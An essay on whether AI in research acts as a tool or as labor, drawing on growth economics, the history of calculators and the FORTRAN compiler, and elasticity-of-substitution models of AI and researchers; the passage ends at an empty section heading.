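# AI in research: is the distinction between tool and labor well defined?

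## What does it mean to call AI labor rather than a tool?

During the twentieth century, many research tools came to do mental work, including electronic calculators, statistics programs and compilers (programs that turn the code people write into instructions a processor can carry out). Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write research code, solve mathematical problems and run experiments. Economists, forecasters and AI developers disagree about how much this will speed research up, and much of the disagreement is about whether AI counts as a tool or as labor. A tool makes its user more productive, while labor is the work itself, which in research has mostly meant people's working time. The record of earlier tools is a fair guide to AI's effects if AI is one more tool, but it may be a poor guide if AI is labor, because building more AI would then resemble hiring more scientists.

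### The past-tools argument

The past-tools argument predicts from that record that AI will not greatly speed up science, because earlier research tools did not. In support, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times more transistors than people had at hand in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. The published version of the essay, which Timothy Taylor quotes on the blog Conversable Economist (2026), makes the comparison with the best computers of the early 1970s. US income per person has grown at roughly 2 percent a year since the 1870s, through electrification, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Jones adds that many of these inventions automated part of research itself, for instance through better scientific equipment, apparently without changing the long-run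 growth rate.

Income per person is a crude measure of how fast science advances. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research more directly, treating growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Across industries, products and firms, they found that the effective number of researchers had risen substantially while their productivity had fallen sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping up that doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each one contributed less than an eighteenth as much to the pace, even though chip designers are unlikely to have lacked computers.

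There are at least two possible explanations for the lack of visible acceleration in growth. The tools may have done little, or they may have done a great deal while the remaining problems got harder about as fast. Jones (2025) raised the second possibility in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, suggesting that growth would have slowed without a steady supply of big new ideas and that AI may simply be the next idea that keeps it at 2 percent. The growth record cannot settle which explanation is right, because nobody has observed the 1990s chip industry without computers. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the tools produced no visible acceleration, which is much weaker than the claim that they contributed nothing. The weaker claim is still enough for a sceptic about AI, because science does not speed up if AI only offsets the growing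 difficulty of research.

Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise growth rates, but more slowly than enthusiasts expect. He attributes the delay to "weak links", the parts of a process that hold back everything else. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

### Tasks, coverage and bottlenecks

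To see how weak links work, suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a short nap improves memory, and the study takes 100 hours of work: 10 to choose the question and design the study, 40 to run sessions with volunteers, 30 to calculate the statistics by hand, and 20 to write up the result. Each of these is a *task*, a distinct piece of research work. *Task coverage* is the share of research work, weighted by human working time, that a technology can do. A statistics program that does all the calculation has a task coverage of 30 percent. The other 70 hours consist of *human-only tasks*, which people must do because the technology cannot yet do them.

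If the program were 100 million times faster, the study would still take 70 hours of the psychologist's time, just as it did when the program needed a minute. The human-only tasks would then be a *bottleneck*, something that limits the whole because other parts cannot make up for it, just as more statistics cannot make up for sessions that nobody ran.

Task coverage depends on whose hours one counts. The program covers 30 percent of the working week of a psychologist who calculates by hand, but almost none of a psychologist's week today, because hardly anyone still spends hours on that arithmetic. Once everybody has a successful tool, the work it took over no longer counts toward the measure, so it is easy to forget that people ever did that work.

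### The reply

People who expect AI to speed research up a great deal usually answer the past-tools argument by saying that earlier tools helped researchers, whereas AI does the researchers' work. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a clear early statement of this answer in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). He describes a loop in which ideas lead to more minds and more minds lead to more ideas. Computers "play a role in innovation", he argues, but they had not already set off this loop because people remain the bottleneck, and the number of people grows slowly. AI that automates "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement" would change this. Such systems could copy themselves, so the supply of minds would no longer depend on population.

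Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply the same distinction to AI research in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They describe the systems of early 2025 as assistants for writing code, analyzing papers and generating training data. They say a future system that automates every task in AI research could "substitute for any remote R&D workers" at the leading companies. Soon after such a system exists, they expect, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

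By 2026, AI was being described in the language of staffing. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball predicted that the effective "workforces" of the leading AI laboratories would grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, with AIs that never sleep making up most of the staff.

In the versions from Karnofsky and from Eth and Davidson, a future AI system counts as labor because it does *all* the activities, or *every* task, while today's computers do only some. Within months, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky accepted as about right the objection that if AI could automate only 99 percent of what scientific progress requires, the last 1 percent might plausibly hold everything up. AI systems might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but fail to get regulatory clearance.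 He replied that fully automating a fairly small set of activities, such as making computers, solar panels and robots, might be enough. But on that account, an AI system at 99 percent could be in the same position as the psychologist's statistics program, even though it would automate much more of the work.

A single success with AI does little to show whether it is a tool or labor. Jones spent a couple of hours one morning solving a growth model at a whiteboard. He then gave the same problem to o1 Pro, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and five minutes later he had five pages of equations and the right answer. He admits to some luck, since the model also makes mistakes. The experience made Jones think that AI already makes him more productive at finding ideas and that it might one day replace him at it. His example is consistent with both, and which description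 turns out to be correct depends on whether the job still has work for him to do in the two hours he saved.

The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known sceptical statement. It describes AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and groups it with electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter of the same name, they say that the parts of a workflow AI takes on are unlikely to be its bottlenecks, because earlier technologies already achieved most of the possible gains there. They say the real bottlenecks persist because of regulation and other outside constraints.

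This is a sharper form of the past-tools argument than the one about transistors because it gives a reason why the next tool should disappoint. That reason is strongest where AI does the same kind of task as earlier tools. It is much weaker for a system that starts choosing hypotheses, which people did themselves when they used earlier tools. Narayanan and Kapoor concede something close to this in a footnote, where they say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own design.

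Someone who prefers the word "tool" can still make ambitious forecasts. In AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Eric Drexler describes AI research as being automated through specialized tools that researchers increasingly orchestrate, and rejects the idea of a single entity that rewrites itself. He also expects the automation of research tasks to become comprehensive eventually.

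### The objection, and three claims inside one word

The reply's reasoning also applies to calculators and compilers, which did work that employers had paid people to do, such as long calculations and translating programs into machine code. If doing researchers' work makes something labor, these machines were labor too, yet scientific progress did not visibly surge.

Growth economists tend to take this for granted. In slides for the Hoover Institution (2025), Jones defines automation as replacing labor in particular tasks with machines and algorithms, and his past examples include textile looms, steam engines and computers. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) give a preliminary estimate for key sectors of the US economy: at the task level, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labor productivity. They conclude that the main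 benefit of automation comes from replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines on a growing share of tasks. In this account, AI continues a long process of machines replacing labor, with no point at which tools stop and labor begins.

The objection is right about one meaning of "labor". But calling AI labor can involve at least three separate claims, and people who do so usually have more than one in mind.

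- **The replacement claim:** the technology takes over hours of human work.
- **The headcount claim:** a laboratory can add the technology in place of one more researcher.
- **The autonomy claim:** the technology works without a human operator.

Calculators satisfy the replacement claim as well as any AI system does, so that claim cannot distinguish labor from a tool. The headcount claim is harder to satisfy, because a laboratory that is short of a colleague does not solve its problem by buying a second calculator, and a tenth would help even less. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another, and the headcount claim is in effect that this elasticity is high between AI and researchers.

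Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) shows what calling AI labor means in an economic model. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a task can be performed by machines or people. Coey suggests adding a third input, "digital labor", whose stock grows with investment in AI. This could ease the main drag on growth, which is the slow increase in human labor. The suggestion is sensible, but the new input enters each task just as machines do, as an amount added to the others, and firms also build up machines by investing. Digital labor would differ from machines in how productive it is and at which tasks, and calling it "labor" doesn't change the equations. Coey also doubts that every task should be modeled as pure replacement, since people often use AI in a kind of joint production.

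The autonomy claim is separate from the others. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, is concerned with it in *Import AI 455* when he puts the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. He means a system that could plausibly build its own successor unaided. The contrast in safety debates between "tool AI", which people operate, and "agent AI", which pursues goals by itself, concerns only the autonomy claim. Headcount does not require autonomy, since a new research assistant who needs instructions every morning still counts as a worker.

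Of the three claims, the reply to the past-tools argument depends on the headcount claim, because earlier tools left people scarce and only something that can stand in for additional people removes that scarcity. But "in place of one more researcher" could refer to a single task or to a whole project. A calculator can stand in for one more person who calculates, but not for one more person on the whole project, where someone must also choose the question and run the sessions. Ball imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for improvements within current methods and 200 look for new ones. In February 2026 he judged that models could automate large portions of this work but often failed altogether at generating interesting hypotheses and research agendas. If he was right, an AI workforce of hundreds of thousands would mostly add to the work of the 800. That judgment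 can go out of date quickly, and the headcount claim would then be true of more of the laboratory.

Even if AI does add the equivalent of a given number of researchers, that number does not determine how much research speeds up. Ball starts from an estimate that a laboratory's algorithms improve in efficiency by about 400 percent a year. If progress scaled with the number of researchers, having ten times as many would raise that to 4,000 percent, which he thinks unlikely. He also considers 800 percent, 480 percent, and a case in which there are no new gains to find.

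Some bottlenecks have nothing to do with a shortage of people. Eth and Davidson name two in AI research, the fixed amount of computing power available for experiments and the months it takes to train a new model, although they think workarounds are plausible. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor forecasts that weak links will keep limiting growth after 2030 but will mostly not involve human labor, and will look more like limits on energy. If that is right, AI could be labor in the headcount sense, for whole projects and whole fields, and research would still be slowed by constraints that adding human researchers would not have eased.

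## Did calculators and compilers replace research labor?

Calculators and compilers did replace research labor. Some of their designers and users recorded how much work the tools took over and what their staff did afterwards.

### Babbage and the table-makers

In the 1790s the engineer Gaspard de Prony took on a job for the French government, calculating a huge set of mathematical tables, and he organized the work like a workshop. The English mathematician Charles Babbage, who was trying to build a calculating engine, used de Prony's project as his main example in *On the Division of Mental Labour*, a chapter of his 1832 book *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*. He wanted to show that dividing labor saves as much time in mental work as in manual work.

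De Prony's staff worked in three tiers. Five or six eminent mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics turned the formulas into starting numbers, passed these to the bottom tier and received the finished calculations. The bottom tier, up to eighty people, did simple arithmetic. Most of them had been personal servants of the former aristocracy, according to PSW Science's *The 2,132nd Meeting of the Society*, and the work took them nearly six years.

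Babbage meant his engine to replace the whole bottom tier and neither of the others. The eighty people in that tier were about 85 percent of the staff, so the engine's task coverage on this project would have been very high. It would have saved a smaller share of the wages because, as Babbage saw, dividing labor lets an employer buy exactly as much skill as each step needs, and adding needs the least. He also expected that once a machine did the sums, mathematicians would look for better ways of turning formulas into numbers, which was the second tier's job.

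### Calculating machines at the Nautical Almanac Office

Babbage never finished his engine, and about a century passed before calculating machines routinely did this kind of work. One well-documented case is Britain's Nautical Almanac Office, which calculates the positions of the sun, moon and planets for navigators. The Post's *Handling Figures*, a 1936 newspaper report, describes how the office changed. Until 1926 highly skilled staff did nearly all the calculation by hand with tables of logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Leslie Comrie, a New Zealand astronomer who ran the office from 1930 to 1936, replaced the logarithms with desk calculators. An operator could set two seven-figure numbers, press a button and have the product in about five seconds. By 1936 about a third of the staff were astronomers. The rest were "computers", which still meant people who calculate, and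 the reporter thought many of the young ones could not define a cosine.

The best cost figures are for a bigger machine, a punched-card tabulator that the office rented in 1929 to add up the many terms in the moon's motion. Columbia University's *L.J. Comrie* quotes Comrie's 1932 estimate that the work would have cost £6,000 by hand, a figure he thought was probably too low, and "certainly less than £1500" with the machines. That is a saving of at least three-quarters. The tabulator added a group of cards, printed the total, cleared itself and started the next group without any attention from its operator.

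The machine still needed a lot of attention between runs. Donald Sadler, who joined the office in 1930, describes the work in *A Personal History of H.M. Nautical Almanac Office*. Staff drew cards by hand from many packs, in an order that changed from time to time, and had to keep pace with the machine. Worn cards jammed and tore, and someone had to remake them, sometimes from small scraps. For other calculations, Comrie designed forms that specified even which line to multiply by which. The junior staff usually filled these in one line at a time, and Sadler remembers them dropping a finished packet on the desk and asking what to do next.

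The office also began predicting when the moon would pass in front of particular stars for observers in most habitable parts of the Earth, having previously covered only Britain and its empire. Sadler calls this an enormous additional load. Another labor-saving device, a mechanical model of the moon's shadow, made the extra work possible.

At the Langley aeronautical laboratory in Virginia, the number of people doing calculations grew even though they had calculating machines. According to Smithsonian magazine's *"Hidden Figures" and Human Computers* (2018), engineers there had originally processed their own wind-tunnel data, which tended to slow progress. In 1935 the laboratory set up a pool of five women to do the arithmetic with slide rules and desk calculators. McLennan and Gainer (2012), in *When the Computer Wore a Skirt*, count 75 of these women in 1942 and about 400 trained by 1946,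 and they attribute the expansion mainly to the war. R. H. Cramer, a visitor from an aircraft company, reported in 1942 that the women did more in a morning than an engineer could finish alone in a day. They were also cheaper to employ, as Babbage would have predicted. A junior computer earned $1,440 a year and a junior engineer $2,600. Calculators and new hires together saved the engineers' time, and the figures do not separate their effects.

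Electronic computers eventually ended the occupation. Langley acquired one in 1947 but was still hiring human computers twenty years later. In the meantime, some of these women had begun writing programs for the machines.

### What programmers did by hand

A processor carries out very small steps, such as fetching a number from a memory cell, adding another number to it or storing the result. John Backus led the IBM team that built the FORTRAN compiler. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), he recalls that before 1954 programmers wrote nearly everything in machine language or assembly language. In machine language they spelled out each step as a numeric code, and in assembly language they used a short name for each code.

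To solve a quadratic equation, a programmer had to break the formula into a sequence of such steps, choose a memory cell for every intermediate result, and notice that B/2 appears twice but needs computing only once. To repeat a calculation for each of a thousand numbers, the programmer often had to add instructions that changed the memory addresses inside other instructions on every pass. Many machines also had no built-in arithmetic for numbers of widely varying size, so programmers had to supply it. In an earlier memoir, Backus (1976) remembered this work as fun, largely because the difficulties were so absurd. Everything had to fit into a tiny memory and run fast enough to justify the cost of the machine.

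At a typical computer center in 1954, the programmers cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging (finding and fixing errors) used between a quarter and half of the computer's time. If the two costs were equal, writing and debugging programs accounted for 62.5 to 75 percent of the total. This range may explain why sources give two different figures. Backus's history puts the share at "as much as three-quarters" of the cost of operating a computer. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber et al., 1957), the original paper on the compiler, puts it at roughly two-thirds of the total cost of solving a typical technical problem on a large computer.

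### What FORTRAN took over

FORTRAN, which IBM distributed from April 1957 for its 704 computer, let an engineer write the quadratic formula on one line in something close to ordinary algebra. The compiler then worked out the steps, the memory cells and the changing addresses. Its designers spent 18 person-years building it and expected it to reduce the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been.

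Backus and colleagues gave one example but warned that a single case chosen by a system's own developers is seldom a good measure. A programmer took a one-day course, spent some more time with the manual, and wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The computer translated it in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. The first output was wrong, but the programmer traced the error to one statement and rewrote it, and the second version worked. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging.

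The warning was justified. The example works out at about 21 instructions per statement, while *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) reported an average of 7 a year later. That average excludes ready-made routines, which the 1,000 instructions may include, so a difference in what was counted could explain part of the gap.

Better evidence came from the Service Bureau Corporation, a firm that wrote programs under contract and kept careful records of its costs. With FORTRAN, each debugged instruction cost it about a quarter as much as with hand coding. Backus added that the elapsed time for programming had often fallen tenfold. He also estimated that programming and debugging by hand made up half to three-quarters of the total cost of solving a problem. Cutting that part to a quarter would reduce the total to between 44 and 63 percent of what it had been, since the machine time would still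 have to be paid for.

Users adopted the compiler quickly. By 1958 it was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 66 computers at the installations equipped to use it. If "code" means the instructions a processor runs, a machine was writing most of the code at these sites within about eighteen months.

People still had to decide what to compute and by which method, and to find the mistakes in their own statements. This work often took fewer hours than coding, since Backus and colleagues say that general planning was in many cases a small job by comparison. They had hoped for more in their 1954 proposal, which said FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Backus later called this forecast hopelessly optimistic.

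### "Automatic programming"

"Automatic programming", the term in Backus's 1958 title, was the usual name for systems of this kind. It made sense at the time because programming meant writing out instructions for the processor, and a machine was now doing that. People had already used the name for much simpler aids, such as programs that let them write short names in place of numeric codes or that fetched routines from a library. Some promoters claimed that these systems had an almost human ability to understand what the user needed. Backus recalls that they often turned out to do clerical tasks clumsily, and that they slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten.

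FORTRAN automated part of efficient programming, which many programmers had concluded was creative work that nobody could automate. Its programs ran at about the same speed as hand-coded ones, and the compiler rearranged calculations in ways that astonished its designers.

Some people hoped that "automatic programming" would make the software for US missile defense reliable. The computer scientist David Parnas, who had resigned from a panel advising on that software, discussed the phrase in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He traced the idea to a 1940s paper about what is now called an assembler, a program that let people write a code such as CLA and have the computer punch the right holes in a paper tape. The same phrase later covered FORTRAN. Parnas wrote that it had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available".

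Parnas's remark helps explain why a compiler looks like a tool today but looked like an automatic programmer in 1957. Each time a machine took over a layer of the work, people began to use "programming" to mean the work that was left.

Parnas's remark, however, was about systems in which a person still describes an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure, so that writing the specification is really writing the program. He did not believe that working from other kinds of description would be practical for systems with limited computing capacity and strict deadlines. AI systems can write a program from a description of what it should achieve, without being given the procedure, so "euphemism" fits them less well.

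### Why there were more programmers afterwards

Programming became a far larger occupation in the decades after FORTRAN, although each program took fewer hours to write. If a program took a quarter of the hours it had before, total programming work would have fallen only if people wanted fewer than four times as many programs, and they wanted many more than that.

Some of the new demand came from existing problems that had required too much calculation. Few scientists could afford a calculation like de Prony's, according to PSW Science. As a student at Cambridge in about 1930, Sadler worked on the statistics of series that depend on their own past values, but the amount of calculation effectively ruled out using the ideas in practice. Task coverage counts the hours people work, so it misses calculations that nobody starts because they would take too much work or money. A coverage figure taken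 before a tool arrives can therefore understate how much people will do with it.

Other programs had been out of reach before FORTRAN. By 1958 people were using it to write programs that would play chess, print weather maps and prove theorems in geometry. The geometry program was expected to need about 16,000 machine instructions. Some of the people writing such programs felt the task would have been virtually impossible if they had also had to deal with machine code. Backus and his team had also wanted engineers and scientists who had never been programmers to write programs themselves.

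The compiler also created work. For months after its release, IBM's team tracked down errors that customers reported by telegram, mail and telephone, and IBM hired a new team member to write a simpler manual.

FORTRAN was only one cause of the growth. Computers were becoming cheaper and more numerous, and the armed forces wanted very large programs, including one for air defense. In *Production of Large Computer Programs*, Benington recalls a 1956 symposium where the common goal was to produce instructions for less than $1 a line. But these causes reinforced each other. Backus had seen that as computers got cheaper, programming would account for a growing share of the cost of using them. Without compilers, a shortage of programmers would probably have left much of the cheap hardware underused.

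### Were these tools labor?

Calculators and compilers did replace some research labor. Comrie's tabulator and IBM's compiler each cut roughly three-quarters of the cost of a task that people had done by hand.

The headcount claim holds for only some jobs. Suppose a laboratory employs four coders, and a compiler cuts their work by three quarters. The compiler does what three of them did, and a manager about to hire a fifth coder could install it instead. But if the laboratory needs a physicist to decide which reactor design to simulate, the compiler cannot do that job.

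A second compiler adds little if the first already translates everything the coders write. Calculators and compilers could replace more clerks or coders only as long as there was more arithmetic or coding to do. Forecasts of an AI workforce, by contrast, assume that more copies keep adding more research.

Both machines also fit the autonomy claim, within a narrow task. The tabulator ran through its cards unattended, and the compiler made thousands of small decisions in six minutes that would have taken a programmer days. Later compilers could translate their own source code. But a person still had to judge whether the result made sense. In the 47-statement example, the compiler could not detect that the first answer was wrong, because it had correctly translated a statement that did not express what the programmer wanted.

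## Can one technology be both a substitute and a complement?

After FORTRAN, each program took fewer hours to write, yet the number of programmers grew. In different senses, that makes the compiler both a *substitute* for programmers, meaning an input that takes the place of another, and a *complement*, meaning an input that makes another more valuable as its own quantity increases. Economists have defined both words exactly since the 1930s, and under two of the most common definitions, the same pair of inputs can be substitutes by one and complements by the other.

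### The elasticity of substitution

The British economist John Hicks introduced the elasticity of substitution, written σ, in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) to study how the split of income between workers and the owners of machines changes when labor or machinery becomes more plentiful. Joan Robinson independently arrived at a version that is easier to explain, as Knoblach and Stöckl (2019) recount in *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?* In her version, σ is the percentage by which a buyer raises the ratio of one input to the other when the other becomes 1 percent more expensive by comparison and output stays the same. If σ is 2 and researchers become 10 percent more expensive relative to AI, a laboratory that produces the same amount of research will raise its ratio of AI to researchers by about 20 percent.

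To calculate what two inputs produce together, economists often use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which Kenneth Arrow and colleagues published in 1961. They wrote it for capital and labor. With AI labor X and human labor L, it becomes

Y = [aX^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is research output and a, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on AI. At σ = 1 the exponents stop making sense, but as σ gets close to 1 the function approaches X^a × L^(1−a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. The table below shows the output of a laboratory with one unit of human labor and growing amounts of AI labor, when both have equal weight.

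| σ | No AI | 1 unit of AI | 10 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 4.33 | 30.25 |
| Infinite | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 |

At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so AI beyond the first unit adds nothing. At σ = 0.5, more AI helps, but output never exceeds 2 because human labor is the bottleneck. At σ = 1, output has no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase in AI raises it only tenfold. When σ is above 1, neither input is essential, so a laboratory could produce some research with no people. If σ is infinite, every unit of AI adds the same amount of output, which is the strongest form of the headcount claim.

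### Two tests and two answers

The words "substitute" and "complement" also have several definitions. Stern (2008), in *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity*, blames some of the long confusion about σ on the number of definitions. Two of them matter most here. Under the *marginal-product test*, two inputs are complements if using more of one raises what an extra unit of the other would add to output. Under the *price test*, they are substitutes if buyers use less of one when the other gets cheaper.

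Suppose AI and researchers are the only two inputs, and doubling both doubles output. Rearranging Hicks's original formula for σ then shows how much an extra unit of AI raises a researcher's marginal product. The amount is the marginal product of AI times that of the researcher, divided by σ times output. This is positive for any finite σ above zero, so AI and researchers are always complements by the marginal-product test. They are also always substitutes by the price test, because a laboratory that wants a fixed amount of research uses fewer researchers when AI gets cheaper. Stern makes the same point about two-input production in general.

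The row for σ = 2 shows how this can happen. A little extra human labor adds output at a rate of 0.5 per unit when there is one unit of AI, and 2.75 when there are 100. If researchers' pay matches this rate, it rises more than fivefold, while their share of the laboratory's output falls from a half to one-eleventh. AI is therefore a complement judged by its effect on researchers' pay, but a substitute judged by its effect on their share of output, which is what interested Hicks.

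The result of the price test can also change when the amount of research can grow. According to a textbook formula, if researchers' pay stays the same, a 1 percent fall in the price of AI changes the demand for researchers by s × (η − σ) percent, where s is AI's share of the laboratory's costs, η is the percentage by which demand for research grows when research gets 1 percent cheaper, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and researchers. Cheaper AI increases the demand for researchers if η is greater than σ, so the same technology can be a substitute or a complement depending on how strongly demand for research responds to its price.

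Knoblach and Stöckl follow the shortcut of calling inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. This dividing line makes sense for a laboratory whose total spending on research stays the same when the price of research changes. Its η is exactly 1, so cheaper AI leads it to hire more people when σ is below 1 and fewer when σ is above 1.

### Coding and design

An example shows all of this without the CES function. Suppose a research project needs 10 hours of coding and 10 hours of design, and extra work on one can't make up for missing work on the other. A researcher working alone finishes a project in 20 hours. Then AI takes over the coding, and she finishes one in 10. AI has replaced half of her hours on each project and doubled her output.

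Whether the laboratory hires fewer researchers depends on how many more projects it wants. If it did 100 projects a year and still wants 100, it needs 1,000 hours of researchers' time instead of 2,000. If it wants 200, it needs as many hours as before, and if it wants 300, it has to hire more researchers.

Many laboratories have a fixed budget, so the cost of the AI matters too. The next table assumes a budget equal to the cost of 2,000 researcher-hours, which must cover both people and AI.

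| Cost of AI coding per project, in researcher-hours | Projects a year | Researcher-hours used |
|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 100 | 2,000 |
| 9 | 105 | 1,053 |
| 2 | 167 | 1,667 |
| 0 | 200 | 2,000 |

AI looks like a substitute for researchers when the laboratory first adopts it. When AI is only slightly cheaper than a human coder, the laboratory cuts researchers' time almost in half and gets just 5 percent more research. After that, AI looks like a complement, because every further fall in its price raises the demand for researchers, who do the design work that each additional project needs.

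The amount of AI matters as well as its price. Suppose each project takes 10 hours of design, which only the researcher can do, and 10 hours of coding, and an hour of AI coding is as good as an hour of hers. If she works 40 hours a week, she completes two projects a week without AI, three with 20 hours of AI coding, and four with 40 hours. With 400 hours she still completes four, because she already spends all her time on design. If L is her hours and X the AI's, she completes the smaller of (L + X)/20 and L/10 projects.

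Up to the fortieth hour, then, AI is a perfect substitute for the researcher, and the laboratory can add AI instead of a colleague. After that, more AI adds nothing, but a second researcher, with enough AI coding for both, would add four projects a week, twice what she would have added before AI. So the headcount claim can be true of a laboratory while it has little AI and become false a year later, when it has more.

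*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that may be past this point. By August 2026, Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Output per person had risen, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An hour of an agent's time isn't necessarily worth an hour of a person's, so the six-to-one ratio can't be put directly into the formula. The figures also come from a company reporting on its own staff's use of its own product.

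### The task model

The economists Daron Acemoğlu and Pascual Restrepo developed a widely used general model of this kind. Production consists of many tasks, and technology determines which of them machines are able to do. For each of those tasks,

task output = (machine productivity × machines) + (human productivity × people)

The plus sign makes machines and people perfect substitutes within the task, so a firm uses whichever does it more cheaply. The tasks then combine through a CES function, where σ describes how well one *task* can make up for another. The two kinds of substitution are independent. For example, an AI system may completely replace a human coder even if no amount of code can replace a design. "AI substitutes for researchers" and "AI complements researchers" may therefore both describe the same model.

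In this model, automation has a displacement effect, because machines take over tasks that people did. It also has a productivity effect, because people want more of the output when it is cheaper, and this raises demand for human work on the remaining tasks. If the machine is barely cheaper than the person, as in the table's second row, displacement is large and the productivity effect is tiny. Acemoğlu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so".

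New tasks, the third part of the model, give people work that did not exist before. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic employees have turned to "meta-work", including monitoring chains of agents and building ways to see what the agents are doing. But there may not be enough new work of this kind. In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoğlu and Johnson (2023) argue that AI could either speed up automation without creating jobs to offset it or create new tasks for people with many kinds of skill. They think the technology industry's prevailing aim of matching human ability at every mental task pushes toward automation.

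Displacement is easiest to detect in individual tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured how exposed US workers' tasks were to AI and machine learning between 2010 and 2023, and found that demand for labor later fell in the more exposed tasks. They needed a model to separate this direct substitution from indirect effects, since workers who lose one task can spend more time on others. Displacement is harder to detect in whole occupations, because a change that starts with automating one task can look like augmentation at the level of the occupation (Agglomerations, *The Last Ten Per Cent*). Two occupations with the same average exposure may also fare differently if AI does most of a few tasks in one and a little of every task in the other.

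Forecasts depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks. In January, Anthropic (2026) estimated how much its AI model Claude could add to US labor productivity, based on the time it appeared to save people in a large sample of conversations. With the same time savings, the estimated gain over ten years was 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points a year if σ between the tasks in an occupation was 0.5, about 1.8 points if it was 1, and 2.2 to 2.6 points if it was 1.5. These figures are for the whole economy, and a σ measured for one field may be a poor guide to another.

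### More inputs and more time

Research needs more than two inputs. AI research, for example, uses researchers, AI labor and computing power for experiments. With three or more inputs, the same pair can be substitutes under one version of σ and complements under another.

Suppose AI becomes 10 percent cheaper and a laboratory keeps its output fixed. It uses 20 percent more AI, 2 percent more researchers and less computing power, perhaps because people and AI together plan less wasteful experiments. AI and researchers are complements under the Allen elasticity, long the standard measure, because the laboratory uses more researchers when AI becomes cheaper. They are substitutes under the Morishima elasticity, because the ratio of AI to researchers also rises. The Morishima elasticity can also differ depending on whether the price of AI or the price of researchers changes.

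Blackorby and Russell (1989), in *Will the Real Elasticity of Substitution Please Stand Up?*, objected that nobody had given an intuitive reason for treating the Allen measure as the natural extension of Hicks's idea to more than two inputs. They preferred the Morishima measure, which, unlike Allen's, is enough to predict how shares of income change. Blackorby, Primont and Russell (2007), in *The Morishima Gross Elasticity of Substitution*, found that a version of the Allen measure that lets output vary has all the same failings.

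Stern's answer to this dispute is that "there is no one true elasticity of substitution". He calculated ten versions from one classic set of industrial data and got widely different results. By the Allen measure, energy and capital were complements if output stayed fixed but substitutes if output could adjust. Stern would choose the measure to suit the purpose. That seems right, so the claim that AI "substitutes for researchers" is incomplete until the speaker says what is held constant.

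The answer also depends on how much time a firm has to adjust. A firm designing a factory can choose how many workers each machine will need, but it has much less choice once the factory is built. Knoblach and Stöckl mention this as one explanation for conflicting estimates of σ between capital and labor. They collected 852 estimates for the US economy from 49 studies, and most fell between zero and slightly above 1. They conclude that the σ such studies measure depends on what consumers buy and on institutions as well as on technology, so it is not a fixed property of technology.

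The same may hold for AI. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI and Scale* that automating a task often has a fixed cost, such as training or adapting a model. A laboratory with 200 microscope images to label would probably ask a person to do it, while one with two million might train a model. In their theory, σ between labor and AI therefore results from other conditions, including the scale of the task. Building the FORTRAN compiler likewise made sense only because so many programs would use it.

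Companies also take time to rearrange work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. Interviews with one company's customers can't give a value for σ, but they suggest that counting only layoffs would understate substitution, because it would miss the jobs that companies never advertised.

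### Productivity without automation

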